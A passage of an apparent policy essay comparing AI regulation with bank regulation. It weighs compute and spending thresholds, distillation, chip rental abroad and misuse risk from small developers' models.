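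This is possible because only a few firms make advanced chips. A bank could set up a conduit with lawyers and a credit line, but training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. Transformer argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

That is persuasive for the largest runs but less so for distillation, where $5 million would rent about 1,000 chips for the same period. Sales controls are also not enough if outsiders can rent chips in another country, as Chinese companies have done.

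AI can also do harm that doesn't spread through creditors. When a bank fails, much of the damage comes from other people's claims on it, so lighter rules for small banks make sense, and the authorities can stop a run by guaranteeing deposits. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus could cause a disaster that no emergency loan would contain, even if its developer had ten employees and no debts.

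Size still matters for some AI risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and many businesses depend on, so that one successful attack could make services fail across the economy. Thresholds based on spending or number of users suit that risk fairly well. But a regulator trying to prevent the misuse of a small developer's model would have to know what the model can do before the developer publishes it.
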